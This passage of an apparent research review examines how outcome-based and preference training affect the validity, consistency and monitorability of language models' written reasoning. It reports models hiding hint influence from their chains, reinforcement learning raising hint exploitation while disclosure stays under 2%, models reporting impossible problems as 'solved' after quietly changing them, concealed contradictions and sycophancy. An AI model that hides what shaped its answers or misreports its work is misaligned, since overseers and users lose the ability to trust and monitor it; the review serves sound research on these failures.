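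The earlier argument about shared parameters may reconcile these results. Training on answers discourages a faulty method that usually gives wrong answers, but it does not penalise a shortcut that reliably gives correct ones on a recognisable kind of question.

### What a judge can learn from answers alone

Rewarding only final answers can also improve a model's ability to judge steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a solution, think about it in writing, label each step as valid or invalid, and then decide whether the solution was correct. The reward depended only on the last decision.

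They prove a lower bound on how much information the written thought must contain about the steps. Let $Y$ be the true step labels, $R$ the model's internal representation before it starts thinking, $Z$ the thought, and $P_e$ the error rate of the model's final decisions. Let $D$ indicate whether the solution is correct. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $I(Z;Y \mid R)$ is the information about the steps that the thought adds to $R$.

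The model makes its decision from $R$ and $Z$, so a low error rate means that $R$ and $Z$ together leave little uncertainty about $D$. By Fano's inequality, at most $H_b(P_e)$ bits remain, where $H_b$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability. The thought must therefore supply at least $H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e)$ bits about $D$. Of these, at most $H(D \mid Y, R)$ can be about something other than the steps, because that is all the uncertainty left once the step labels are known. Hence

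$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

Suppose that before the model thinks, it gives a solution even odds of being correct, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and that its decisions are wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits from the bound. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the thought must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If the outcome is still an 80–20 guess once the labels are known, the last term is 0.72 bits and the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore useful only when the steps strongly predict the outcome.

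In mathematics, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The training used 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. The trained model scored higher than any process reward model discussed so far, but slightly lower than o1-mini. Two earlier methods that learn from outcomes without writing out their reasoning scored below 30 with the same amount of data and a similar base model.

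The Qwen3 reasoning model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1% on records of AI agents searching, using tools and talking to users. Fan and colleagues expect weaker results where steps determine success less directly. A direct link is not strictly necessary, though, since the score still rose by about 21 points on Omni-MATH, where right answers often come from faulty reasoning chains.

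The bound concerns a judge's thoughts about a solution it has been given. It does not imply that a model solving a problem will write valid steps of its own. A thought could also contain information about the steps that a reader is unable to find. The bound matters for preference-based training mainly because developers could obtain a judge of steps without paying people to label the steps.

### Chains with fewer errors, and answers that ignore them

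A reasoning chain can lose its obvious mistakes without becoming a valid argument. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, a study of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model trained with GRPO on grade-school problems. They have GPT-4o translate each chain into formal logic, and they call the chain coherent if GPT-4o finds no false premise, misapplied rule, arithmetic slip or formatting error. A valid chain must be coherent in this sense, but coherence doesn't guarantee a proof.

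On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions were coherent, compared with 0% for the base model, whose wrong answers could not count as coherent by definition. Problems that both models solved allow a fairer comparison, and coherence improved on those too, reaching up to 96% after training.

Samineni and colleagues did not measure validity, which they considered impractical at scale, so they were cautioning readers about interpretation, not reporting that validity stayed the same. GPT-4o's labels were also poor, matching human labels on 57.8% of a test set in which half the responses had no errors, so a judge that never reported an error would have scored 50%. Palandye and colleagues' results for the same model were in the opposite direction but came from a very small sample. Neither experiment can establish the direction of the effect.

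The evidence of harm is clearer in models that answer questions about images. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained such models with reinforcement learning and found that with further training, accuracy rose but the answers increasingly disagreed with the chains of thought. They call this a loss of faithfulness, but they define faithfulness as agreement between the chain's conclusion and the final answer, which this report counts as consistency across steps.

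The same mismatch appeared in five released models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zhao and colleagues started the reasoning chain with a false claim about the image and let the model continue. Many of the correct answers followed chains that had argued for a different option. We would expect such silent corrections from the formula for an answer-only reward. The models that best withstood the false claims were also the most inconsistent, even on unaltered questions.

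The chains may have been easy to ignore because the models hardly needed them. When a prompt suppressed the reasoning, accuracy changed by less than 2 points in 21 of 25 comparisons, and the largest changes were improvements. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found something similar in text-only puzzles, many of which models could solve without a chain. RLVR did not generally make answers depend more on the chain, or make it easier for another model to derive the answer from it. On matrix manipulation, the written reasoning often shrank to a plan or a partial restatement of the required operations, with no intermediate results for a reader to check.

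Adding a reward for agreement between the reasoning chain and the answer restored consistency in the image models. Training on misleading captions made the models harder to mislead but did not stop the drift, and combining this training with the agreement reward risked making the models collapse onto shortcuts. Closed commercial models were generally more consistent on the same tests. Zhao and colleagues infer that the problem comes from current open training recipes rather than from the task itself, although outsiders do not know how the closed models were trained.

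### An early gain in monitorability

RLVR can also make chains more revealing, at least for a while. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model for 800 steps on different kinds of data. They planted hints in test questions and had another model read the chains to detect the hints' influence. The monitorability score is this monitor's success rate on cases where a hint had an influence, multiplied by its success rate on the rest. If the monitor catches 80% of the influenced cases and correctly clears 75% of the others, the score is 0.60.

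The table shows average gains for the two models on science, programming and general-knowledge questions.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

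Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a similar rise and plateau. The contrast between the two phases is somewhat exaggerated because the first column shows the best result from the early phase, which may be partly luck, and the second shows progress from that peak.

The training data mattered as much as the timing. Training on science questions slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's monitorability on science questions. Of the single kinds of data, instructions with checkable constraints helped most, and they also helped when used last. The distilled model's best score was 0.566 with 600 steps on the other three kinds followed by 600 on instructions, compared with 0.420 without instructions, though the combined schedule was also longer.

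Monitorability did not reliably improve with performance. When trained on instructions alone, the distilled model became more monitorable but less capable. With mathematics data, raising the limit on response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens improved its performance slightly but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. Training on hard problems gave a monitorability score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model rarely solves hard problems and so gets too few rewards to develop consistent patterns of reasoning.

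Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to this narrowing of the model's responses and to greater attention to the prompt, and they find no sign that answers rely more heavily on the chain. The more monitorable versions tended to pay less attention to the chain when writing the answer. But attention is only a rough guide to what causes an answer, and a more direct test gave mixed results. When they changed the conclusion at the end of a chain, the more monitorable versions of Qwen3-4B were more likely to change their answers accordingly. In the distilled model, the relationship varied between subjects. The gains therefore seem to make hints easier to detect, but they don't show that the written steps produced the answer.

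### Proofs that software can check

In mathematics, a program can check the steps as well as the answer. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and its software accepts a step only if it follows from the stated assumptions and earlier results. A Lean version of the tank problem would have to state the outflow as an assumption. If the proof set the outflow to 0, any later line that subtracted 2 litres a minute would produce an error.

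A recent example is OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which offers three ways to be met. It held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows as

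$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from a polynomial factor, which is slower than $2^{cn}$ for any fixed $c$. The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

If Lean accepts a formal proof, every step in that proof is valid, an assurance that no rater or reward model discussed so far can give. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, just as someone has to confirm that an outflow of 0 is the right reading of "the drain is closed". Stefan Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement expresses the intended result correctly. He also calculated that the algorithm in the paper he was checking is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which that paper does not mention.

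The guarantee also depends on the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that let a bogus proof a few lines long pass in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The refutation of the hypothesis also has support outside Lean, because Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

A checked proof can be almost impossible to follow. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, published in China Science Daily, Xu Yue (2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the hypothesis that OpenAI used AI to refute, found the first version of the proof he received completely unreadable. He and his colleagues prepared a clearer version before the release, and a working group plans to produce one that people can read in full. Even a reader who checks every line may miss the idea. In *Reading Messy Proofs*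 (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student verifying each step of a difficult proof, then having nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

Lean also checks only the finished proof, which can pass even if the model contradicted itself, abandoned assumptions or recalled an argument from its training data while producing it. If developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, every line of the proof affects the reward, but the chain of thought before it remains unscored, like the working behind "12 minutes".

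## Tests of how trained models handle assumptions and contradictions

Automatic answer checking works only for questions that have an answer. A user's question may leave out a number, state two facts that cannot both be true, or rest on an assumption that the user later corrects. Researchers have written many such questions to test whether models notice the problem and whether they act on it. Most of these tests use finished models, which have usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference-based training and often RLVR. The tests therefore show how well models handle assumptions after all of this training, but few can isolate the effect of preference-based training.

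### Questions with a missing number

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li et al., 2025) tests models on 582 grade-school problems from GSM8K, each with one necessary number deleted. In the tank problem, this would mean omitting the rate of inflow. A good response declines to answer or asks for the number. The table shows how often three reasoning models wrote that the question might be unsolvable and how often they responded well.

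| Model | Doubted the question while reasoning | Declined or asked for the number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's responses | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 16.0% |

On average, R1 first expressed doubt about the question around its second step. It then reread the question, guessed at what the user meant and tried out assumptions, but usually answered anyway. Its responses averaged 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 for the intact questions. GPT-4o, which does not write a long chain first, declined to answer 46.9% of the time, using about 200 tokens. OpenAI's o1 did best, declining 55.7% of the time, so long reasoning does not always lead to this failure.

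The gap between noticing a flaw and acting on it may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests. R1 wrote "wait" three or four times per response even on intact questions, so some of the doubt it expressed about the flawed ones could be habitual wording.

Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on right answers teaches models to keep reasoning when they should stop, and that other models learn this habit by imitating the resulting chains. They tested the second idea by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 of R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. The model then wrote longer responses to GSM8K questions and declined fewer of the flawed ones. The experiment compares a model before and after training, but it used imitation rather than preference-based training.

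### Questions with a false or contradictory premise

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, inserted contradictions and mistakes into 1,200 mathematics problems. They gave each flawed problem to 15 models twice, once alone and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors.

| Model | Objected without the instruction | Objected with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
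| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

Every model could find most of the flaws when told to look. That does not mean it had noticed them and kept quiet when nobody asked, although R1's chains show that this sometimes happens. One problem contains two conflicting statements: Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, and she uses 182 yards. R1 noted the contradiction in its chain, decided to ignore the fraction, and based its answer on 182 yards. Its answer to the user did not mention the conflict.

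Li and colleagues suggest that alignment training may favour completed answers over criticism of the question. This is plausible, since a rater may well prefer a response that solves the problem to one that criticises it. But they did not test this idea, and the models in the table differ in far more than their preference data.

Newer models do much better on some tests of this kind. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One version in each pair was solvable, and a single changed value or assumption made the other physically impossible. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The mechanics imply that the beam's left end rises by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that puts it 2.84 mm lower. Models had to finish with "solved" or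 "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at mechanics does not fully explain the differences. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 solvable problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, compared with Opus 4.8's 7. Sonnet 5 often did the calculation that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the beam problem, it took the gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

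Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject impossible problems in 12 of 90 attempts. They stated the flaw in all 12 responses, but in 11 the model replaced the problem with a solvable one, answered that, and reported the original as solved. A reader of the whole response would find the changed assumption, so these failures are much milder than R1's failure to mention the yarn. But in five of the 11, the change appeared only in the prose, and a program that read only the status would have seen "solved" in all 11.

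The wording of the status also affected the results. Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked them to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, and three solved fewer valid ones. A model can apparently reject more problems without getting better at telling valid ones from impossible ones.

Performance is weaker on everyday requests. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) tested models as recommendation assistants on 4,623 flawed requests, such as one for a book with type larger than 12 points when the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each pointed out 58% to 60% of the flaws. When they pointed out a flaw, they usually identified its cause and responded sensibly, for instance by asking for clarification.

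Chen and colleagues conclude that detecting the flaw is the main bottleneck, but their main scores depend only on the response the user sees. If a model's reasoning chain identified that the type sizes were missing but its response recommended a book anyway, it would be scored as not detecting the flaw. The bottleneck could equally be that models detect flaws but don't object to them in their responses.

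Models may also overlook an invented fact more easily than a missing one. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a question that asks for a total in dollars although the problem contains no prices. When the question began with an irrelevant remark about where Jones was born, the model said it could not determine the total. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42 without comment.

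A reader could take "given that" as a request to suppose the price is $3, so using that price isn't necessarily a mistake. The models' responses to the paper's other examples are harder to excuse. When asked about a passage on the Normans, models sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented figure. A reader checking that reasoning would get the wrong source for the assumption, even if the arithmetic was correct.

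Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct response to contradictory premises. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, so any answer follows. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark in which models choose one of three labels, counts "Indeterminate" as correct when the premises conflict, but its prompt does not tell models to use the label this way. A model that chooses another label may have detected the contradiction but interpreted the instructions differently.

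### New information and pressure from the user

Assumption tracking also requires a model to revise its answer when, and only when, it has good reason to. In the tank problem, the model should change its answer if it gets a report from someone who has inspected the drain, but not if a user merely insists that the answer is 15 minutes. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) adds a third case, in which the report comes from an unreliable source and the model should reject it.

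Preference pairs cannot teach a model to tell reliable inspectors from unreliable ones if the preferred response is always to resist a bare assertion and to update on a reasoned report, whichever inspector wrote it. Swapping which inspectors are reliable would change no prompt or preference label, so each model's loss would stay the same. Training therefore would not favour a model that can tell the inspectors apart.

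The paper's remedy is to let the source's reliability determine which response is preferred. Preference optimization on these pairs taught a model to update on evidence or reject it depending on the source, while supervised imitation of the same target responses did not. This is one of the few results on assumptions that isolate preference-based training. It counts against the strong form of the claim but is compatible with the weak form, because the labels depended directly on how the model ought to treat the evidence.

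The test measures when a model defers to a source that contradicts its answer, which is a narrower skill than revising a derivation. In the tank problem, the new information removes an assumption in line 1, and the model has to rework everything that depended on it. A model could learn when to defer to a source without learning to revise a derivation this way.

Ordinary preference data may teach models sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user seems to believe. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for consistency. Citing work by Sharma and colleagues, they explain that training on human preferences can reward agreement even when the user is wrong. They also note that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it was too sycophantic.

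This explains how preference data could cause reversals, but not how many it causes. In the before-and-after comparisons described earlier, DPO made both Mistral-7B and OLMo-3 somewhat harder to sway with suggestions in the prompt. Neither comparison included a user arguing with the model over several turns, where raters' preference for agreement might matter most.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tested how trained models respond to critical questions about arguments they had written. The models mostly defended themselves competently. When they gave ground, they tended to add conditions rather than switch to the opposite view, usually without retracting their earlier statements.

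Adding a condition is often the right response to a good objection, but the reader also needs to know that the original statement no longer holds without that condition. For example, a model might first say that a tank fills in 12 minutes and later say that this is true only with the drain closed. The evaluation marked down answers that stated their conditions only after the questioning. It also found 144 outright self-contradictions, all in defences that did not sufficiently support their conclusion.

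### Contradictions within a context

A model that searches for information before answering may retrieve documents that disagree with each other. One may be out of date, experts may hold different opinions, or none of the documents may support an answer. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models to write out their reasoning about such documents in a fixed order. The model first judges whether each document supports an answer, then classifies the conflict among the documents, and then writes an answer with citations or refuses to give one.

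The training set contained about 860 examples, and the test set contained 736 questions, of which the model should have refused 128. Refusal F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's refusals that were warranted and the share of the 128 questions that it refused. The table shows the scores before and after training, with a 1,965-word prompt that explains the procedure in detail and with a 40-word prompt that barely describes it.

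| Model | Refusal F1, long prompt | Refusal F1, short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 → 0.911 | 0.031 → 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.367 → 0.905 | 0.015 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.255 → 0.926 | 0.015 → 0.934 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.352 → 0.826 | 0.000 → 0.839 |

With the short prompt, the untrained models almost never refused when they should have. To test whether the written reasoning mattered, Mishra and colleagues trained two of the models on only the final answers from the same examples. With the short prompt, these models did worse on every measure than the versions trained with the reasoning, and the largest gap was in the share of refusals that were warranted.

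All of this training was supervised, with the models imitating reasoning that the researchers had prepared, so it provides no evidence about what preferences can teach. The comparison with answer-only training also doesn't show why the traces helped. Unlike the bare answers, the traces contain a verdict on every document, and those extra labels might have been enough without any connected reasoning. Mishra and colleagues plan an experiment to separate the effect of the labels from that of the reasoning.

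The models improved mainly at deciding whether to answer. They adopted the correct conclusion more often in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, which is close to chance. For future work, Mishra and colleagues propose preference training on pairs of traces that differ only in how they classify the conflict. Like Step-DPO, this would apply the preference to a single step, but that step would be a judgement about contradictory evidence.

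Chains of thought can also contradict themselves when the question is sound. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) describe a problem about Raj, who has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number left $y$ and wrote $y = 2 \times y$, which is true only if $y$ is zero. It later wrote $y = 2 \times 70 = 140$ and continued without acknowledging the change. Arcuschin and colleagues found such unacknowledged corrections in several finished models, though apparently fewer than earlier researchers found in older ones.

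### Contradictions between separate answers

Scoring responses one at a time cannot rule out contradictions between them, so these need separate tests. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 7,400 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and collected ten reasoned answers to each question. The questions compared attributes such as the areas of counties, the lengths of books and the release dates of films.

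When asked to compare the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes in all 25 attempts with the films in one order and in 23 of 25 with the order reversed. The model lacked one film's release date and supplied whichever date made "yes" correct, though each chain of reasoning looks reasonable alone. In other cases, a model used the same facts but changed its standard, for example by measuring a city within its official limits for one question and including the surrounding area for the other.

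A pair of questions counted as contradictory only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one than on the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of that type, and the error had to go in the same direction as that lean. These conditions exclude most random inconsistency. By this standard, four models that are now old contradicted themselves on 19.6% of pairs (Gemini 1.5 Pro), 16.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking), 5.3% (DeepSeek-R1) and 3.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget).

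Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a much larger thinking budget raised its rate to about 7.4%, or 551 pairs. With the small budget, it had often said it lacked the information to answer, but with the large one it reasoned its way to an invented fact. This explains only part of the increase, because the small-budget version had declined to answer at least once in only 104 of the 551 pairs.

The wording of a question might instead affect which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reason from those facts as usual. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because probes could partly detect the bias towards yes or no before the model began to reason. The user gets two contradictory answers under either explanation.

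One comparison in the study bears on preference training. The pretrained model Llama 3.1 70B contradicted itself on 15.6% of pairs, and the finished model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 12.4%. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that sycophancy learned through RLHF cannot be the only cause of the contradictions, and the pretrained result supports that. The drop of about three points is much weaker evidence of what preference training does, because it reflects every stage of post-training and a change of model version, and the pretrained model was also following five example answers written by the finished one.

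Current models look more consistent when they are tested by asking the same question repeatedly. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that a coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options. They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They collected 20 responses to each question from every model and had Claude Opus 4.8 group them, separating two responses if nobody could sincerely hold both positions.

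If a fraction $p_k$ of the responses falls into group $k$, the incoherence score is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

The score is 0 when all 20 responses are compatible, about 0.20 when one conflicts with the other 19, and 0.69 when they split evenly between two positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged a score of 0.06 and kept to a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

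This does not conflict with the results on reversed pairs. A model that always answers yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" would score perfectly on repeating its answers. Graham and colleagues also designed their test to catch only glaring contradictions, and they do not claim it proves these models coherent.

The same test shows that training can easily damage consistency. Graham and colleagues examined versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as insecure code or answers that exploit a scoring rule. These versions had incoherence scores 0.10 to 0.85 higher than the original model. When asked to describe itself 20 times, the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Adding written reasoning to the training examples helped but did not restore the original consistency, while mixing ordinary examples into two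 of the datasets did. The training was again supervised fine-tuning, so the results are evidence about narrow data of any kind more than about preferences.

A model's choices between options can also contradict each other. In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed three tests of what they called logical preference consistency. A model that ranks A above B and B above C should rank A above C. It should make the same choice when the options appear in the opposite order, and it should reverse its choice when asked which option is worse. Graham and colleagues cite a related finding that models which choose A over B often fail to choose an improved version of A over B, regardless of their capability. A reward model automatically passes the first of the three tests because it scores each option with a single number, but a language model trained on those scores may not.

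*The Epistemic Cost of Preference Optimization* (Atri) proposes a protocol for directly measuring how preferences affect consistency. A "pressure ladder" would vary the preference pressure, an "evidence toggle" would vary whether the model has access to evidence, and evaluators would look for contradictions across related questions. A pilot tested whether the protocol was feasible, and an audit examined what papers on logical reasoning leave unreported, so the "cost" in the title is better read as a hypothesis than as a measured effect.

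Such a protocol would require more than one training run at each level of pressure. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) trained models with DPO at different values of $\beta$ and tested them on fixed questions. Two training schedules that ended at the same $\beta$ produced models with measurably different scores, so a single comparison before and after DPO could reflect the schedule as much as the preferences.

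### Training for consistency

Pres and colleagues argue that sycophancy, contradictory facts and some unfaithful reasoning have a shared cause, which is that developers specify and score behaviour one response at a time. Their alternative is a function $\phi$ that scores related responses together. Let $R$ be a relation between two questions and $S$ the relation that should then hold between their answers. Then

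$$\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2) = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)\big] - 1,$$

which is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not.

Some relations require the answer to stay the same. Adding "I think it's 15 minutes" to the tank question should not change the model's answer of 12 minutes. Others require the answer to change in a particular way. Doubling the inflow with the drain closed should halve the filling time, so a model that answers 12 minutes for 10 litres a minute should answer 6 minutes for 20 litres a minute. A tester can check this without knowing the right answer to either question.

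Developers can already train for some of these relations. Self-consistency preference optimization, which Pres and colleagues cite as a treatment for inconsistent reasoning, creates preference pairs based on how often a model gives each answer. If a model solves the tank problem 16 times and answers 12 in ten solutions, 15 in four and 20 in two, a solution ending in 12 becomes the chosen response and one ending in 20 becomes the rejected response. The method doesn't require a known correct answer, but it also doesn't check the steps, so a solution with faulty reasoning can be chosen if it ends in 12.

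Consistency training often aims to make models ignore irrelevant cues. One version adds the user's opinion to a prompt and trains the model to give the same response it gave without it. Other versions match the model's internal activations across the two prompts, or how often it shows some behaviour. These methods have reduced sycophancy, but Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training increased it in models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic.

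That result illustrates the main objection, that a model can be consistently wrong. A model that misreads the tank's volume as 60 litres will answer 6 minutes for the slower inflow and 3 for the faster one, and so pass the halving test. Training on majority votes has the same weakness, because it makes an error more common if most of the model's solutions share it. A model can also avoid contradictions if its answers contain very few claims.

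Pres and colleagues accept that training on consistency alone can lead to such degenerate solutions. Their reply is to combine it with an ordinary objective $\mathcal{L}$ that rewards good individual answers:

$$\max_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]\Big].$$

The effect depends on $\lambda$, the weight on consistency. Suppose $\mathcal{L}$ gives one point for each right answer to the two versions of the tank question.

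| Answers for 10 and 20 litres a minute | Points for right answers | $\phi$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 6 minutes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 and 5 minutes | 1 | −1 | $1 - \lambda$ |
| 6 and 3 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two right answers always score highest. But if $\lambda$ is greater than 1, a model that cannot yet get both right scores higher with two wrong answers than with one right and one wrong. The consistency term can extend a correct answer to related questions only while the ordinary reward is strong enough to preserve that answer.

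The other safeguard Pres and colleagues suggest is to train for consistency last and limit how far the model moves from where it started. This would make the model less likely to collapse into vague answers, but it would also preserve any errors the model already makes consistently.

Critics could also object that writing down the right relations is no easier than specifying good behaviour. Pres and colleagues answer that it is usually easier to see that two responses conflict than to write two that agree, and that current models can do much of the checking. This is convincing for the tank, where the check is a single division, but less convincing for long arguments, since the judges in earlier experiments often missed faults in hard solutions. Pres and colleagues also advise using human feedback sparingly to judge explanations, because people are easily persuaded by one that merely sounds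 right.

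## Tests of whether released models' written reasoning can be traced

Tests of traceability, like those of assumptions and contradictions, mostly use finished models, so they cannot show which training stage made the written reasoning more or less reliable. To find that out, researchers need to test checkpoints from each stage, as in the OLMo-3 comparison.

Researchers test traceability by planting a hint in the prompt or altering the chain of reasoning, then checking whether the answer changes. Comparing answers alone is not enough, because when a model gives contradictory answers to a question and its reversed version, at least one answer must be wrong, but each chain may still have produced its answer.

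### Hints that models follow without mentioning

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The written reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint, so brevity probably doesn't explain the omissions.

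When the Anthropic researchers trained a model with an outcome reward, its disclosure of hint use rose modestly and then levelled off, much as monitorability did in later experiments by Xiong and colleagues. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their written reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. A model can raise an outcome reward by using a helpful hint but not by reporting it, so any improvement in disclosure is a side effect.

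Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hints on 12 open models, using 498 questions from GPQA and MMLU, a collection covering 57 academic subjects. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included a hint. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates in the Anthropic experiment are not typical of all reasoning models. Model family and training method predicted disclosure better than model size did. However, Young's labels for training methods, such as "RL" and "SFT+RL", do not distinguish training on preferences from training on checkable answers.

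These rates depend heavily on how researchers identify a disclosure. Three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, and for hints about the user's opinion, some of them agreed with each other little more often than chance. The rates also vary with the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

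By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% in the answer text. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. But a model can use a keyword without recognising that the hint influenced it, and an answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning. A user who sees only the answer is still unlikely to learn about the hint.

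An omitted hint does not make the rest of the chain unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Suppose the tank question doesn't specify whether the drain is open, and a stray note giving 12 as the answer leads the model to assume that it is closed. The model then works out 120 ÷ 10. Its chain describes the calculation that produced the answer, which a reader could check, but not why the model assumed the drain was closed.

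Models that act as agents can also pick up hints from emails, notes and browsing histories. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions on contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. The researchers counted a chain of thought as disclosing the influence only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer, because a chain can mention the user's views without indicating that they shaped the response.

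Every model disclosed less often when the evidence came through a tool or when it had to infer the user's views from raw material. The gap in disclosure rates between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo-3.1-32B.

Gema and colleagues also measured undisclosed influence as a share of all the responses they counted:

$$U = F(1 - V),$$

where $F$ is the share of responses that follow the user's views and $V$ is the share of those that disclose it. If a model follows the user's views half the time and discloses this in 60% of those cases, $U$ is 20%. This avoids the problem with the OLMo-3 concealment rates, which covered only responses that followed the hint. By this measure, undisclosed influence was more common in every model when the evidence came through a tool, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed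 that difference by at most 7 points.

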